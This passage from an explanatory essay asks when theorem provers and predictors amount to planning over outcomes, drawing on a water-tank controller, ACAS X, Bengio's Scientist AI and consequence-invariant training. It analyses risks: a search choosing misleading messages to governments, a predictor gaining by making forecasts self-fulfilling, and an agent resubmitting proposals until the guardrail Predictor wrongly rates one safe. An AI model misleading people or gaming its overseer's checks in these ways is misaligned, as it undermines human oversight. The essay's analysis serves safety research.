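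Another problem with the argument is that it also applies to plainly dangerous systems. Suppose someone ran Bostrom's agent, which turns the solar system into computers, inside a perfect simulation with artificial camera images and imaginary rockets. It would perform the same computation as in the real solar system, but nobody would conclude that the real agent isn't planning over real outcomes. The two cases differ in what the cameras and rockets are connected to, and the tank differs from the game in the same way.

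A more informative question is what the model contains. The tank's model contains levels, pump settings and draws, but not the engineer, so the search can't select a controller for its ability to fool the engineer. If the interventions in the climate theorem included messages to governments, and the model predicted how governments would respond, the search might select a misleading message because it would get a treaty signed. This could happen without any motive to deceive, just as the synthesis tool slugs produced a maze strategy that trapped the obstacle without any motive to trap it.

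The argument also requires the computation to be the same in both cases, which is true of a fixed algorithm but not of a language model. A language model computes differently when its prompt contains "water tower" than when it contains "board game", and training may have made it behave differently too. Engineers can replace the words with neutral symbols, but a capable language model might still recognise a climate model from its equations.

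Yudkowsky would expect a very good trained prover to be close to a general planner, since people prove theorems with faculties that evolved for other purposes. One commenter questioned this evidence. Evolution never selected anyone for proving theorems, so people would have to reuse other abilities whether or not the task requires them. The human example therefore tells us little about a system trained on theorems alone.

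### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has since promoted a different way to separate knowledge from goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that is not an agent. It would help researchers, including those who work on AI safety, and act as a guardrail on agents that other people build. In the formula S(R(*x*)), it would supply R, the predictions, without scoring outcomes or searching for an *x*.

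*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a formal argument that this is possible. The core of the system, called the Predictor, learns to approximate

P(statement | data),

the probability that a statement is true given everything in its training data. The data keep claims separate from facts. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that said on a certain date that its product was safe. The Predictor takes this as evidence that the company made the statement, and whether the product is safe remains a separate question. The same separation is meant to let it learn about people's goals without adopting them.

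The training also never rewards a prediction for its effects. To see why this matters, suppose a predictor publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 10%, depositors stay calm and the chance really is 10%. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but they don't get the same score. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. For an accurate forecast *q*, the average error is

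*q*(1 − *q*),

which is 0.09 for the calm forecast and about 0.01 for the alarming one. A predictor that training rewards for accuracy after publication would therefore do better by ruining the bank. *AI Safety* uses the term "consequence-invariant training" for methods that remove incentives of this kind, including incentives to conceal information or gain influence.

A Scientist AI would have far more knowledge of the world than the synthesis tool for the tank, but its Predictor doesn't select anything, whereas the tool selects a controller. A short program could add the selection. It would query the Predictor for the probability that each of the tank's 32 memoryless controllers keeps the water within its limits, then install the controller with the highest probability. The combination would be planning over outcomes, even though the Predictor only answered queries. *Safety from Honesty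 in a Disinterested AI Predictor* accepts this. Its guarantees concern agency that arises inside the Predictor, and they don't prevent anyone from making the Predictor part of an agent. Where a system needs agency, separate code with guardrails is supposed to provide it.

If Soares is right that most of the work in planning is describing what actions lead to, a good Predictor would be most of a planner. That makes it useful but also easy to misuse. Keeping the search in a separate program still has an advantage, because people can read and restrict it. In a trained agent, the predictions and the search may be mixed in one network.

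In 2021 Yudkowsky dismissed the related hope that an AI that only predicts text might save the world. He said the AI would need fully general abilities to predict text about deep, goal-directed reasoning, so nothing would be gained. Scientist AI partly answers this objection, because it is trained to find what is true rather than to imitate what people write. But it would still have to predict what clever agents will do. The formal argument describes what a successful training process would produce, and only experiments can show how close real training comes to that.

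As a guardrail, the Predictor might help with a problem that Dalrymple and colleagues raised in 2024. A chatbot's specification could forbid advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but people can't reliably read the beliefs of a black-box model. An honest Predictor would state its beliefs as probabilities. However, an agent that can keep submitting proposals will eventually find one that the Predictor wrongly rates as safe. *AI Safety* therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also includes independent verification and operational controls.

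### Four questions about a search

The label "theorem prover" doesn't settle whether a system plans. Four questions do most of the work:

- Does the search choose an artefact, such as a plan, a controller or a program, or only the steps of a proof?
- Does the model describe something in the actual world?
- Does the search select candidates by their effects in the model?
- Does the result take effect without any further choice by people?

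If the answer to the first three is yes, the search is planning over outcomes. The fourth is about how much control people keep.

| Search | Chooses an artefact? | Models the actual world? | Selects by modelled effects? | Takes effect without further choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | no | no | no | nothing to run |
| Proof about seL4 | no | yes, a program on a computer | no | no, people decide whether to use the kernel |
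| Green's robot | yes, a plan | yes, roughly | yes | yes, if the robot acts on the plan directly |
| Tank, proof about controller A | no | if the tank exists | no | no, an engineer decides |
| Tank, synthesis | yes, a controller | if the tank exists | yes, but only to exclude unsafe ones | no, an engineer decides once |
| ACAS X, optimiser | yes, a table of advice | yes | yes | no, developers and pilots decide |
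| ACAS X, prover | no | yes | no | no, developers decide |
| AI-written sorting routine | yes, a program | no | no, only by its output | depends on the user |
| AI-written hospital access rules | yes, a rule and a program | if the AI predicts what staff will do | if the AI uses those predictions | depends on the hospital |
| Climate theorem | yes, an intervention | as far as the climate model is right | yes | no, people can reject it |

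Some of these answers are not clear-cut. In the seL4 work, the prover searched only for a proof, but failed attempts led people to change the kernel. The people and the prover together were therefore choosing a design based on its modelled behaviour.

The result of a search can turn out to apply to the actual world after the search has finished. Someone who solves the board game for fun may later notice that the strategy also works as a controller for a water tower. The search was not planning for the tower when it ran, but it produced the same controller that such planning would have.

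A search can also produce an output that has enormous effects without selecting it for those effects. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who promise a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a claim about whole numbers. That proof would matter more than any pump controller, but the prover would have accepted it only because it was valid. Similarly, controller B keeps the water in the tank fairly high, but a tool that selects for small circuits doesn't pick B for that reason.

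A finished device may contain no search. In flight, ACAS X mostly looks up scores in a table, and controller B is a single inverter. Yudkowsky made the same point about cats, which catch mice partly with reflexes that involve no obvious search at the time and work because earlier failures adjusted them. An engineer who inspects only the finished controller could miss the planning that produced it.

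The person who retypes DNA strings into an email adds no safety, because they can't tell a harmless string from a deadly one. The tank's engineer is in a much better position, because there are only 32 memoryless controllers. The engineer can work out where each one keeps the water and reject those that leave the tank nearly empty.

Reviewers of a geoengineering scheme would be somewhere in between. They could read the specification and trust the proof checker, but they might not understand why the scheme works or how it would affect things the model leaves out. They could regain some of the choice by asking the prover for several very different schemes, each with a valid proof, and comparing them on points the specification doesn't cover.
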